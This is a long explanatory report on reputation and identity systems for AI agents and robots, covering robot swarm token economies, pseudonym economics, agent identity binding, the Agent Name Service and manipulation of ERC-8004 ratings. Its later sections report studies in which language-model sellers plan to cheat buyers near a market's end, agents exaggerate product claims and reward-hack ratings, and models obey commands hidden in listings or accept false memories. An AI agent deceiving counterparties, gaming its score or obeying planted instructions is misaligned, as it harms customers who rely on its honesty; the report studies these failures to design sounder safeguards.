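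Owners soon wrote on forums and social media about ways to protect their scores. Some said they had driven through amber lights to avoid braking hard. Others said they had driven on empty roads at night, or run up miles on Autopilot, which was exempt from most of the penalties. These anecdotes don't show how many people drove this way or whether anyone crashed as a result. Tesla's finance chief said in October 2021 that customers who used the score were 30% less likely to have a collision than those who did not. But these customers had chosen to be scored and may have been more careful to begin with.

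The reports show a weakness in using hard braking as a measure. It helps predict collisions because it often means a driver noticed a hazard late, but once the hazard is there, braking hard is usually the right thing to do. If a city marked down delivery robots for sudden stops, the operator would have a reason to make them less likely to stop for a child.

### False messages between connected cars

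Some new cars broadcast their position, speed and direction several times a second so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a hazard. A faulty or hacked car could falsely report a stationary vehicle around a bend, and the cars behind might brake for it. Every message carries a digital signature and a certificate showing that an approved device sent it, but the message can still be false.

The receiving car therefore checks whether the message is plausible. Suspicious signs include a car that seems to jump 300 metres in a tenth of a second, two cars that report the same position, and a car that the receiver's radar should detect but doesn't. The receiver can ignore the suspicious messages and send them in a report to a central body called the misbehaviour authority. Because a report could be mistaken or deliberately false, the authority compares reports from several cars before it decides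 whether to revoke the suspected car's certificates. A car whose certificates are revoked can still drive, but other cars ignore its messages.

Lasting certificates would make this simple, but they would also let anyone with a row of roadside receivers follow a car around the city. Carmakers and the US Department of Transportation designed the Security Credential Management System to prevent such tracking. It gives each car about 20 certificates a week, and the car keeps switching between them. It also divides information among several organisations, so that the one that signs certificates doesn't know which car they are for, and the one that knows the car can't read them. The misbehaviour authority can trace a sender only if both cooperate.

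Revocation then raises a practical problem, because a car may hold certificates for the next three years, or about 3,000 of them. Listing them all for every revoked car would take too much data. The system solves this with two secret numbers for each car, called seeds, which two separate organisations hold. Each seed changes every week according to

next week's seed = H(this week's seed)

where H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. Every certificate contains a value computed from that week's two seeds, and neither seed is enough to work it out. To revoke a car, the authority publishes both of its current seeds. Other cars can then compute the values in all its certificates for this week and later weeks, and reject any message that uses them. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, so the car's trips in earlier weeks stay private.

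Europe's system mostly works more slowly. The authorities refuse to issue new certificates to a misbehaving car, but the car can keep sending messages until its current certificates run out.

Engineers have tested the central decision-making mainly in pilots and simulations, so there is little evidence about how often it would revoke an honest car's certificates. Revocation also applies only to false messages, so a car that tailgates can keep its certificates as long as it reports its position correctly. Still, the design could help with delivery robots, which pass people's homes all day. A robot could broadcast a changing number that only the city and the operator, acting together, could trace to a particular machine. Pedestrians could quote the number in complaints, but the public couldn't use it to track the robot to a customer's home.

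### Robot swarms that stake tokens

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local contact, without a central controller. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo had the robots in a swarm judge one another's reports without a central authority (*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, *Science Robotics*, 2023). "Byzantine" robots are those that deviate from their intended behaviour because of a fault or an attack.

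The robots had to estimate the share of white tiles on a floor, which was 25%. Each small wheeled robot wandered over the floor, recorded the colours beneath it and sent its estimate to robots within 10 centimetres. The robots maintained a blockchain among themselves, and a program on it combined the estimates.

A robot had to deposit tokens with every estimate. If the estimate was close enough to the swarm's current average, the program accepted it and paid the robot a reward. Otherwise, the robot received nothing. All the robots also got a basic allowance at longer and longer intervals, so that they all had enough tokens to report at the start. Robots that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

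The researchers used up to 24 physical robots and up to 120 simulated ones. Even when 9 of the 24 robots (37.5%) always reported 0% white tiles, the swarm's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. With a quarter of the robots faulty, the median error was below 2.1 points with tokens and above 6.5 points when the researchers simply combined all the readings. In the larger simulated swarms, also with a quarter of the robots faulty, the error stayed below 3 points.

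Two honest robots also lost out in a longer simulation. They sent inaccurate estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and from then on earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots. The setting was also easy, because one robot could have done the task alone, the group's membership was fixed, and the faulty robots sent either zeros or random numbers. The researchers warned that smarter robots could get around the rules.

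In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots trained a shared AI model, and some hostile robots behaved well at first to collect tokens. When three or more did this, they earned more tokens than the honest robots and could take control of the training.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues returned to the tile task in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026). The original program accepted estimates within 10 percentage points of the average, so they simulated hostile robots that always reported 9 points below it. The program accepted these reports, and the average drifted towards zero. In another simulation, half of the initial robots were faulty, and the honest robots that joined later could not correct the result because the program rejected their accurate estimates as outliers. Robots had earned tokens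 for agreeing with the group, and agreement indicates accuracy only while most of the group is accurate.

In their alternative, robots vote to expel suspects. Each robot makes its own list of suspects by a method the others can't see, and the swarm expels any robot on at least half of the lists. A newcomer must contribute a certain number of valid estimates before it can vote. In one simulation, 12 honest robots faced hostile newcomers, and two more arrived for every robot expelled. When newcomers needed only one valid estimate to vote, they voted out honest robots and at times made up the entire swarm. When they needed ten, they still peaked at 80% of the swarm, but their share fell below a third after the researchers stopped adding more.

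The voting method also expelled honest robots. The white tiles lay in clusters, so a robot that spent most of its time in a white corner gave an honest but unusual estimate. A delivery robot that works on the city's most broken pavements would be at the same disadvantage if the city compared its delays with the fleet average. Zakir and colleagues also tested their method on eight physical robots, once in each of four settings, and the results broadly matched the simulations.

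In all these experiments, tokens and votes worked by shutting out bad robots. The robots followed fixed programs and had no owners who could lose money, so the experiments did not test deterrence. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a commercial setting by having robots with competing owners buy and sell information. But a pedestrian whose way is blocked cares about what the robot does rather than the information it sells, and other robots may have no measurements of that behavior to compare.

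## Whether a record stays attached to the agent that earned it

An operator can separate an agent from its record by dropping a name that has a bad record, or by keeping a name that has a good record and changing what acts under it. Economists studied the first problem long before AI agents existed, because people on the early internet could change their names for free.

### What free names cost a market

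Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; final journal version 2001) models a large market in which strangers meet in random pairs each round and choose to cooperate or cheat. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up how each name has behaved, and players occasionally cheat by mistake.

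If nobody can change names, a simple rule works. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round, so cheating isn't worthwhile unless players leave very quickly.

This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat and come back as a newcomer. In theory, the players could deter everyone by threatening to cheat one another forever once anybody has cheated, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for good.

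A sturdier rule makes newcomers pay dues. Established players cheat newcomers with probability q, and newcomers put up with it. Suppose an established player cheats when the rule calls for cooperation, gaining 1 point. With probability 1 − α it is still in the market in the next round, now as a newcomer. It loses 2 points if it meets an established player who collects dues. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the 1 point it could have collected itself. Leaving mistakes aside, cheating doesn't pay as long as

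(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), established players must cheat newcomers in at least 58.5% of their meetings (q ≥ 0.585). The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95.

An established name has to be worth enough more than a new one to stop players from cheating and returning under another. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than transferring value from newcomers to established players. Starting newcomers on small deals is less efficient because the value of the larger deals they could have made is lost. Spending caps for new agents have this drawback, although they also limit what a dishonest agent can steal.

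The 5% loss depends on the payoffs in this game, where cheating gains a player only as much as one honest deal. For an operator on a 2% commission, one theft is worth fifty honest orders, so the dues would have to cost a newcomer roughly that much, and few honest operators would accept that.

### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

The market could charge for each name instead. In the same game, with a tenth of players leaving each round, a fee of about 1.1 points would deter cheating, because a cheat would have to pay it again to return. But a fee high enough to deter wealthy players may exclude poor ones. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players who care a hundredth as much about money as poor players do. Deterring them would take a fee of about 111 points, while a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 points before leaving. A stake is easier on honest players because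 they get it back, but someone has to judge who has misbehaved.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that each person can get only once. A trusted intermediary checks the applicant's identity and issues one name per "arena", such as an auction site, but does not need to learn which name the applicant uses. They compare the cryptography to sealing the chosen name in an envelope with carbon paper. The intermediary signs the outside without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the paper inside. Players cheat anyone with an ordinary name, so everyone chooses the once-only kind. This restores nearly full cooperation without imposing dues or fees on newcomers.

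For AI agents, the once-only name would have to be issued to the operator, because software can produce any number of applicants. An operator can also set up a new company cheaply, so the intermediary would probably have to check who owns each company. Even then, the name would identify only the operator, who could still change the agent's software every night.

### Why Hu and colleagues think agents can't hold a record

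Hu and colleagues conclude from this second problem that better names will not rescue reputation. They draw eight preconditions for it from biology, economics and computer science. In plain words:

1. The rated party lasts, so old ratings describe whoever acts next.
2. Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
3. The same parties deal with one another repeatedly.
4. The rated party and the community both remember what happened.
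5. Other people can see how it behaved, or get reliable reports.
6. Losing reputation hurts it enough to change what it does.
7. A new identity is expensive.
8. Others notice when an offender loses out, and learn from it.

The researchers argue that people roughly meet these conditions because each person has one lasting body that can suffer and is hard to duplicate. An AI agent has no such body. The researchers doubt whether punishment can work on software, and they also give three reasons why an agent's record does not stay attached to it.

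Their first reason is that an operator can swap the parts behind a name. An agent combines a model with instructions, memory, tools, a program that coordinates them and the information it is handling at the time. Most agents in a 2025 index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so much of the difference between products came from the other parts. An operator can even run a team of agents with different models under one name. Some researchers have proposed giving agents permanent identifiers, like aircraft tail numbers. Hu and colleagues object that an aeroplane stays physically the same and needs new certification after a modification, whereas an agent can change without anyone outside noticing.

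They also argue that an agent's persona, the character it presents, shifts with its instructions. In one study they cite, telling a model to adopt a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, conversations that resembled therapy sped up a model's drift away from its trained character about sevenfold. Both findings concern conversation, whereas a purchasing agent mostly handles part numbers and prices. An operator who rewrites the agent's instructions has simply swapped another part. The separate danger is that someone else changes the agent's behaviour, for example a supplier that hides instructions in a quotation.

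An agent's description of itself doesn't help much in checking whether it is still the same agent, because the description can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave 16 invented identities, each with a "parent" identity it descended from, to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, making 48 combinations. All 48 named the parent when asked directly, but only one did when asked to describe itself in four sentences, including where it came from. In a follow-up with eight identities, the number of self-descriptions that contained three key identifiers rose from none to seven when the prompt named the fields.

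Their third reason is that agents are very easy to copy. An operator can replace a punished agent with an identical one in seconds. A rival can also send a trusted agent many queries, train a model to imitate its answers and run the imitation under another name.

### A new model, a copy and a sale

Suppose the purchasing agent has completed 900 good orders and no bad ones, and its operator installs a different model overnight. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) would treat it as the same agent, because it defines an agent's continuity by its identity, memory and own code, and treats the model as a replaceable part that shapes current behaviour. This definition is reasonable for the agent's user, who wants it to remember unfinished work. But the engineering firm needs to know whether the old orders predict the next one, and keeping the same memory doesn't settle that. If the new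 model misreads metric threads, the agent will order the wrong bolts even if it remembers the firm.

An agent's record can remain useful even when the agent is copied. If the operator runs a thousand copies with the same configuration, one record describes them all, and pooling their orders reveals rare faults sooner, as it does in a fleet of robots. The copies need separate records only once their memories or instructions diverge. A rival's imitation can't sign messages with the original's key, so a customer who checks the key will find a new agent with no record. Hu and colleagues worry that the imitation will gain credibility by behaving like the original, but that can happen only if customers judge it by its behavior without checking the key.

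A sale is harder to detect because the buyer also gets the key. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) describes a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The agent's customers see no change. ERC-8004 makes such a sale easy because its tokens are transferable.

Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Tadelis in which skilled sellers sell their names to less skilled ones, making reputations less informative but not worthless. A buyer that has paid for a good record also has a reason to protect it, unless, like Sine's supplier, it can earn more by misusing customers' trust. A score-keeper should therefore record the date of any sale and show the conduct before and after it separately.

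### Companies, small changes and operators

Companies also replace their parts, yet they have reputations. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation ultimately rests on people, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who may face prosecution. For deterrence, the same is true of an AI agent with a known operator, so this reply weakens their case. Companies differ more clearly from agents in how fast they change. An agent can change completely between two orders, while a bolt supplier that replaces a tenth of its staff in a year keeps most of its habits, as the new employees learn from the old ones.

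Many changes are much smaller, however. An agent whose operator rewords its greeting will probably order the same bolts as before, so Hu and colleagues go too far when they argue that an agent's score is systematically misleading, whereas a person's is merely imprecise. They accept that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated agents, worked while identities and configurations stayed fixed. A score-keeper could measure how well a record still applies after a particular change, for instance by giving the old and new versions the same hundred test orders. Zhao and Zhao outline a before-and-after test of this kind for an agent's identity, but their experiments compared separate agents and never followed one through a change of model.

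A third reply is to attach the record to the operator. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services, whose operators people can identify. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents in long chains and some agents run without an owner. An operator's record can show how carefully it tests updates and whether it refunds customers, and that information still applies after a change of model. A customer learns less from it about any particular agent, because an operator with fifty reliable agents can still release a bad one.

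### Binding the record to the configuration

The most technical response is to make the agent's configuration its identifier. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype. The operator runs the agent's program through a function that produces a short digital fingerprint, which becomes the agent's identifier. After an identity check, the operator registers the fingerprint on a blockchain next to its own identity record. When the agent deals with a stranger, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the program it is running matches the registered fingerprint. The stranger can check the proof in milliseconds without seeing the code. The agent also presents a credential showing that its operator authorised the task.

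*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) specifies what the fingerprint could cover, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its instruction template, its tool permissions and its safety policy. The agent would prove at startup that all of these match the registered version.

Keeping a record attached to the agent that earned it is difficult when the operator rents its model from another company. A proof about the operator's program can show which model the program requested, but it doesn't by itself show which model answered. Providers also update their models without notice, so an operator may not know that its agent has changed.

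Hu and colleagues favour such binding and want any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory to trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation. They list "the granularity problem" as an open question without discussing it. Changing a single comma produces an entirely different fingerprint, which doesn't show how much the agent's behaviour will change. Resetting the score after every change would keep frequently updated agents from building up a record, but if changes are ignored, the record describes software that no longer runs.

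The table uses the beta formula to show the problem for the purchasing agent with 900 good orders. A middle option keeps part of the old record, in this example the equivalent of 20 good orders.

| Rule after the model change | Score at once | After 10 good orders | After 6 good orders and 4 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the change | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Reset completely | 0.500 | 0.917 | 0.583 |
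| Keep the equivalent of 20 orders | 0.955 | 0.969 | 0.844 |

If the score-keeper ignores the change, a model that gets four in ten orders wrong still looks almost perfect. A complete reset reveals the fault quickly, but at first it makes even an excellent update look no better than an agent with no record. The middle option responds to bad orders while keeping part of the record. The figure of 20 is arbitrary, and the score-keeper could keep more of the record when the new version does well on the test orders.

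Deciding whether the fingerprint should cover memory is harder still. The purchasing agent adds to its memory after every order, so a fingerprint that covered memory would give it a new identifier each time, and no record would contain more than one order. If the fingerprint left memory out, someone could tamper with the agent's memory without changing its identifier. In one attack that Hu and colleagues cite, researchers planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success just by sending them queries.

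A complete reset also lets an operator escape a bad record, as free names do. The operator could change a comma in the agent's instructions and start again at 0.5. An operator whose agent has an excellent record would have a reason to delay a safety fix, because installing it would erase the agent's score. The score-keeper can avoid both problems by linking each version to the one before, keeping the old records visible and never resetting the operator's own record.

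### The Agent Name Service

Several companies now offer "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on the identity checks banks run on customers. According to Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026), these checks establish an agent's identity, authorisations and permissions.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open standard that ties agents to internet domain names and records each agent's chain of versions. The Linux Foundation took it on in November 2026 with the support of eleven organisations. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* explains that an operator first proves that it controls a domain. The operator then receives certificates for the agent, and the registration goes into a public log. Each version has its own name, such as ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com. A system that receives a request from the agent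 can check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it and that the agent holds the right key.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April 2026 draft by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, sets out the design. Whenever an operator changes what an agent runs or can do, it must register a new version and obtain a new certificate, but the domain stays the same. A separate scoring service can therefore collect reputation under the domain and still identify which version handled each order. If the operator supplies a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies, the service can also combine the records of all its agents.

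If version 1.0.1 is faulty, the operator restores the code from 1.0.0 and registers it as 1.0.2. A score-keeper that relied only on version numbers would treat this proven software as new, but a fingerprint of the code would show that it matched 1.0.0.

The draft also requires the registration authority, which issues the certificates, to revoke the old registration if it detects that someone else has taken control of the domain. The authority checks control again at each renewal and new version, and a monitoring service watches the domain's ownership records. These checks should detect the sale of a domain, but if Sine's supplier bought the whole company, they would probably miss it, because the domain would still belong to the same company with the same identifier.

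Supporters of ANS say it can do more than the April draft describes. Sine, an executive at GoDaddy, writes that businesses can use it to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. The Linux Foundation (2026) also promised a way to check that an agent's code remains unchanged. Under the draft, the log proves only which version the operator declared and when. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of the running code to future work. An operator that changes the purchasing agent's instructions without registering a new version could therefore keep its certificate. GoDaddy also has a commercial interest, since it sells domain names, and its employees hold three of the five initial seats on the project's steering committee.

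A domain name also typically costs only a few pounds a year, far less than an operator could gain by stealing a single £2,000 payment. By Friedman and Resnick's reasoning, that price will not stop the operator from cheating and returning under another name. The company identifier would make returning harder, but it is optional. Registration requires only a domain, a version, an address where the agent can be reached and a request for a certificate, so an agent can have a valid ANS name without its customers knowing which company runs it.

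When the operator proves which company it is, the engineering firm can complain to that company, look up its other agents and refuse to deal with it again under any of its names. The firm still doesn't know whether the agent will order the right grade of bolt or favour a supplier that pays a commission. Courtney and colleagues therefore keep identity separate from audits and from behavioural reputation, which other services must supply from evidence such as transaction records and disputes.

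## False ratings and other ways of gaming the score

Even when a record belongs to the right agent, it can mislead because its reports are false, or are true but leave out what matters. The second premise, that reports reflect conduct, can fail in at least seven ways. The table gives an example of each for the purchasing agent.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| False praise | The operator pays a supplier to report perfect orders |
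| False complaints | A rival reports wrong bolts from an order it never placed |
| Sybil attack (one party posing as many) | The operator opens 200 accounts and rates its own agent from each |
| Retaliation | The operator marks down every firm that complains, so firms stop complaining |
| Choosing easy tasks | The agent turns down any order with an unusual thread |
| Building a record before a fraud | The agent fills ninety £50 orders, then keeps the money for a £20,000 one |
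| Optimising the measure | The agent buys whatever arrives soonest, because its score depends on delivery dates |

### The ratings on ERC-8004

The most detailed evidence comes from ERC-8004, an open ledger where almost any account can rate an agent. Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
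|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings without evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents whose ratings all come from flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

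Raters can attach a file that identifies a payment or a task, but almost none do. The researchers also found that only 6.2% of the raters on Base had ever sent anyone the type of payment that agents use there. Some of the others may have paid in another currency or used a free service, but the ledger contains no evidence that they were customers.

An attached proof of payment is also weak evidence that a rating is genuine, because the system doesn't verify the proof. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with such a proof came from flagged raters, the same share as among ratings without any evidence.

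Manipulating a score is cheap because a rater pays only the network's fee, and because most agents have so few ratings that a single perfect one raises the typical agent's score above 90. On Base, agents with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, which is about 259 times the cost of one false rating but still very little money. The study did not establish whether anyone had lost money by relying on a false score.

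Many ratings also can't be compared. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, the median rating was 4 but a quarter of the ratings were 86 or higher, apparently because some raters scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

### How reliable the flags are

Every new account needs some of the network's currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some first. Xiong and colleagues looked up each rater's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged raters whose trails led back to the same account, even when the trails were on different blockchains. They left out funders that were smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain.

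Cryptocurrency exchanges could produce many false flags under this method. An exchange typically pays withdrawals to thousands of customers from a few shared wallets. These wallets are often ordinary accounts, so leaving out smart contracts does not remove them, and Xiong and colleagues describe no other step that would. If 400 of 1,000 honest raters opened their accounts with withdrawals from the same exchange wallet, the test would flag all 400, although they were strangers.

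Platforms that set up accounts for their users raise the same problem. One of them, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent tokens on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. If a platform like this also sent each user some starting money, its users would look like one coordinated group.

The first-funder test can also miss real coordination. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a perfect score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. The test excludes such accounts, and the researchers found the operator only by tracing who had used the contract.

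The raters' behavior is therefore better evidence than their funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about 74% of the total there, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. Unconnected customers of an exchange would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The case on Base covers less than 1% of that chain's ratings, so its 90.6% flag rate depends much more on the funding trail. Researchers could test the method by removing known exchange wallets, or by applying it to random accounts that have never rated anyone and counting how many it flags.

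Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The drop could be sabotage, but a program that posts thousands of 70s would also lower the scores of agents rated above 70.

Even if many flagged raters are innocent, the figures for missing evidence and for cost still stand, because neither depends on the flags.

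### Why a plain mean fails

Suppose an agent has 100 ratings that average 90, so they add up to 9,000. ERC-8004 accepts almost any number as a rating, up to 10³⁸ in either direction. One entry of −9,000 brings the total to zero, and the mean with it. In general, a cheat who wants to move the mean of n ratings from m to a target t needs a single entry of

(n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

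A score-keeper can prevent this by rejecting anything outside 0 to 100. A cheat then has to submit several perfect ratings, and the number needed is

n(t − m) / (100 − t)

rounded up. To lift an agent from 85 to 90 when it has 100 ratings takes 50 perfect ones, which would cost about 14 cents on Base. Depending on the chain, between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer to reach 90.

### Honest raters who hold back

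Real customers on human platforms also distort the record, mostly by rating too generously, partly because they fear retaliation. Buyers on eBay became more satisfied after 2008, when sellers could no longer retaliate with bad ratings. ERC-8004 makes retaliation possible again because every rating shows the rater's account. If a firm complained, an operator could punish it by giving the firm's own agent a bad rating, which costs less than a cent on Base. A score-keeper can make this harder by hiding both sides' ratings until both have submitted one or a deadline has passed.

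Raters may also not want to harm the person they rate. Filippas and Horton, in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, studied an online marketplace where scores had risen sharply over the years. More satisfied customers explained some of the rise, but lower standards accounted for at least 35 to 45% of it. In their model, the process feeds on itself. If most workers get five stars, four stars cost a worker jobs, so a mildly disappointed customer gives five, and four becomes an even worse sign. The marketplace also tried out a new form of feedback. Raters were candid while it stayed private, and scores began to climb once it became public. The published version of the study, with Joe Golden as a third author, found rising scores on five marketplaces over more than ten years, according to INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?*

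Rating inflation may be a smaller problem where customers' agents write the ratings, because kindness doesn't influence software that measures a bolt and reports its diameter. But a customer firm's managers might still tell their agent to be lenient with a supplier they depend on.

Inflated ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of buyers and sellers to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time despite the inflation. Buyers can correct for it if they know how generous raters usually are. This is encouraging for agents with a long record of real orders, but on ERC-8004 the average rated agent had between 2 and 7 ratings, depending on the chain, and few of those ratings came from demonstrable customers.

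Fake reviews are harder to adjust for because nobody knows how many there are, a point that *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) makes about online shops. The paper also reports that neither people nor machines can tell AI-written fake reviews from real ones. People once had to write fake reviews one by one, but a language model can now produce hundreds of plausible ones in minutes. A score-keeper will probably catch more fakes by checking whether the reviewer bought anything than by examining the text.

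### True reports that mislead

An agent that accepts only orders for standard bolts might get 98% of them right, while a more capable agent that also takes difficult orders gets 90%. It would help to compare agents on orders of similar difficulty and to record how many orders each one refuses.

*AgentReputation* warns that agents can also learn to pass fixed tests without being competent at the work. It suggests generating new tests each time and assigning checkers at random, so that an agent can't arrange to have a friendly checker.

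Fraud is harder to detect when the operator first builds a genuine record. If the purchasing agent fills ninety £50 orders correctly, the beta formula gives it a score of 0.99. At a commission of 2%, its operator has earned £90 from those orders and can now steal £20,000 from a firm that trusts the score. A score-keeper could publish the largest order an agent has completed, so that the firm can see that £20,000 is far more than any order in the record.

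AI agents can come up with such plans themselves. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ran a simulated market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality item and $6 by passing off a poor item as a good one, which cost the buyer $4. Buyers could see only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. The researchers asked sellers about their intentions before they acted, and every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. They also detected "value imbalance", which in earlier research means being honest in small deals and cheating in large ones, at a rate of 23%.

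These figures describe planned rather than completed frauds and come from five runs of one older model. But the pattern is familiar from human markets. Lei and colleagues cite a 44% rise in negative feedback before eBay sellers leave the site.

An agent can also put its score ahead of its work without anyone intending fraud. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes as achieving high measured performance in ways that subvert the designers' intent. If a developer trains the purchasing agent on customer ratings, training will favour whatever raises ratings, including flattering messages and confident excuses.

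Competition can also lead agents to exaggerate. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents told only to compete wrote descriptions for software tools in a simulated shop. With every model tested, their claims grew beyond what the tools could do. With one model, the descriptions became so unreliable that buyers chose tools by their position in the list.

### AI agents as readers of ratings

If customers use software to read the ratings, false praise has to influence the software. Experiments have mostly tested sellers' claims about themselves, but an earlier study, ABxLab, also varied star ratings and found large, predictable shifts in what AI agents chose.

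Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), who summarise that study in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, worked out what such claims are worth in money. They showed language models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the models picked it only half the time. Across seven models and 113,472 trials, each of six kinds of added wording won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

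A model can reasonably pay more for a popular product, since popularity can be a sign of quality. But the models couldn't check the claim that a product was popular, so a false claim would have earned the same premium.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested plainly fake claims in a simulated market, where restaurants and building contractors added invented awards, ratings and customer quotes to their descriptions. Three of the stronger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly ignored these claims, and the dishonest business usually received fewer than one of three possible payments. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest business more when it used fake credentials or reviews. These two and GPT-4o also followed commands hidden in the descriptions, and often sent every payment to the dishonest business as a result.

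The models also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Answering quickly therefore helped a supplier more than being better did, which could make a good record irrelevant.

Checking a claim against other text in the same listing doesn't help if that text is false too. In one case in *SafeGEO* (2026), a seller falsely claimed that a transcription product met SOC 2, a standard for data security. The product moved from 20th to first in an AI agent's recommendations, and the agent listed the false claim as evidence when it checked the requirements. This one selected case doesn't show how often such attacks work. Newer models may resist them better than those in the 2025 experiments, but no model can tell from the words alone whether an audit took place, so the customer's agent should look for a signed credential from the auditor.

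### What Cheng and Friedman proved

Better formulas offer only limited protection against Sybil attacks. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that any symmetric reputation system is vulnerable to them. Traupman explains that a system is symmetric if its scores do not change when accounts swap names. Such a system treats every account alike and computes scores only from the pattern of ratings.

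A symmetric formula fails because a cheat can copy the whole market. Suppose a market has 50 honest agents, and a cheat opens 50 accounts that rate each other exactly as the real agents do. The formula cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so the fake version of the best agent gets the same score as the best agent. Giving everyone the same score would remove any gain from copying, but it would also make the scores useless.

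The solution is to calculate reputation starting from particular accounts, such as the customer's own or a few that the customer trusts. The fake market then has no effect on the scores unless someone connected to the trusted accounts vouches for part of it. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note that Cheng and Friedman proved certain asymmetric systems Sybil-proof. They argue that resisting the most profitable attacks takes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

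The theorem doesn't settle whose trust to start from. If each customer starts from its own contacts, two customers can see different scores for the same agent, and a firm with no contacts sees nothing useful. If everyone starts from the same few accounts, someone has to choose them, as with EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. The theorem also assumes that new accounts are available without limit, so it doesn't rule out a symmetric system in which each operator can get only one account. It also doesn't establish how much a cheat would gain, and a small gain may be tolerable. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines the trade-offs among resisting Sybil attacks, needing no trusted party and working in many settings, and aims for a system that tolerates such attacks.

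### Remedies and their costs

Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 accept a rating only if it refers to a real payment or task. Somebody would have to verify that the payment went from the rater to the rated agent, which is difficult. The researchers could look up the payment numbers for 669 ratings on Base, and 668 of these led to the same shared escrow account, which holds money until a job is done, so the payment itself did not show which agent had earned it.

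Even a verified payment may come from the operator's own second account. A marketplace's commission makes this more expensive. A 5% commission on forty fake £60 orders would cost the operator £120, compared with about 11 cents for forty unsupported ratings on Base. The commission would deter someone who wants to win a few small orders, but not someone planning to steal £20,000.

If a reputation system uses the median rating instead of the mean, a cheater needs to control about half of the ratings to set the score at will. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, flagged raters wrote more than 90% of the ratings, so they would often determine the median too.

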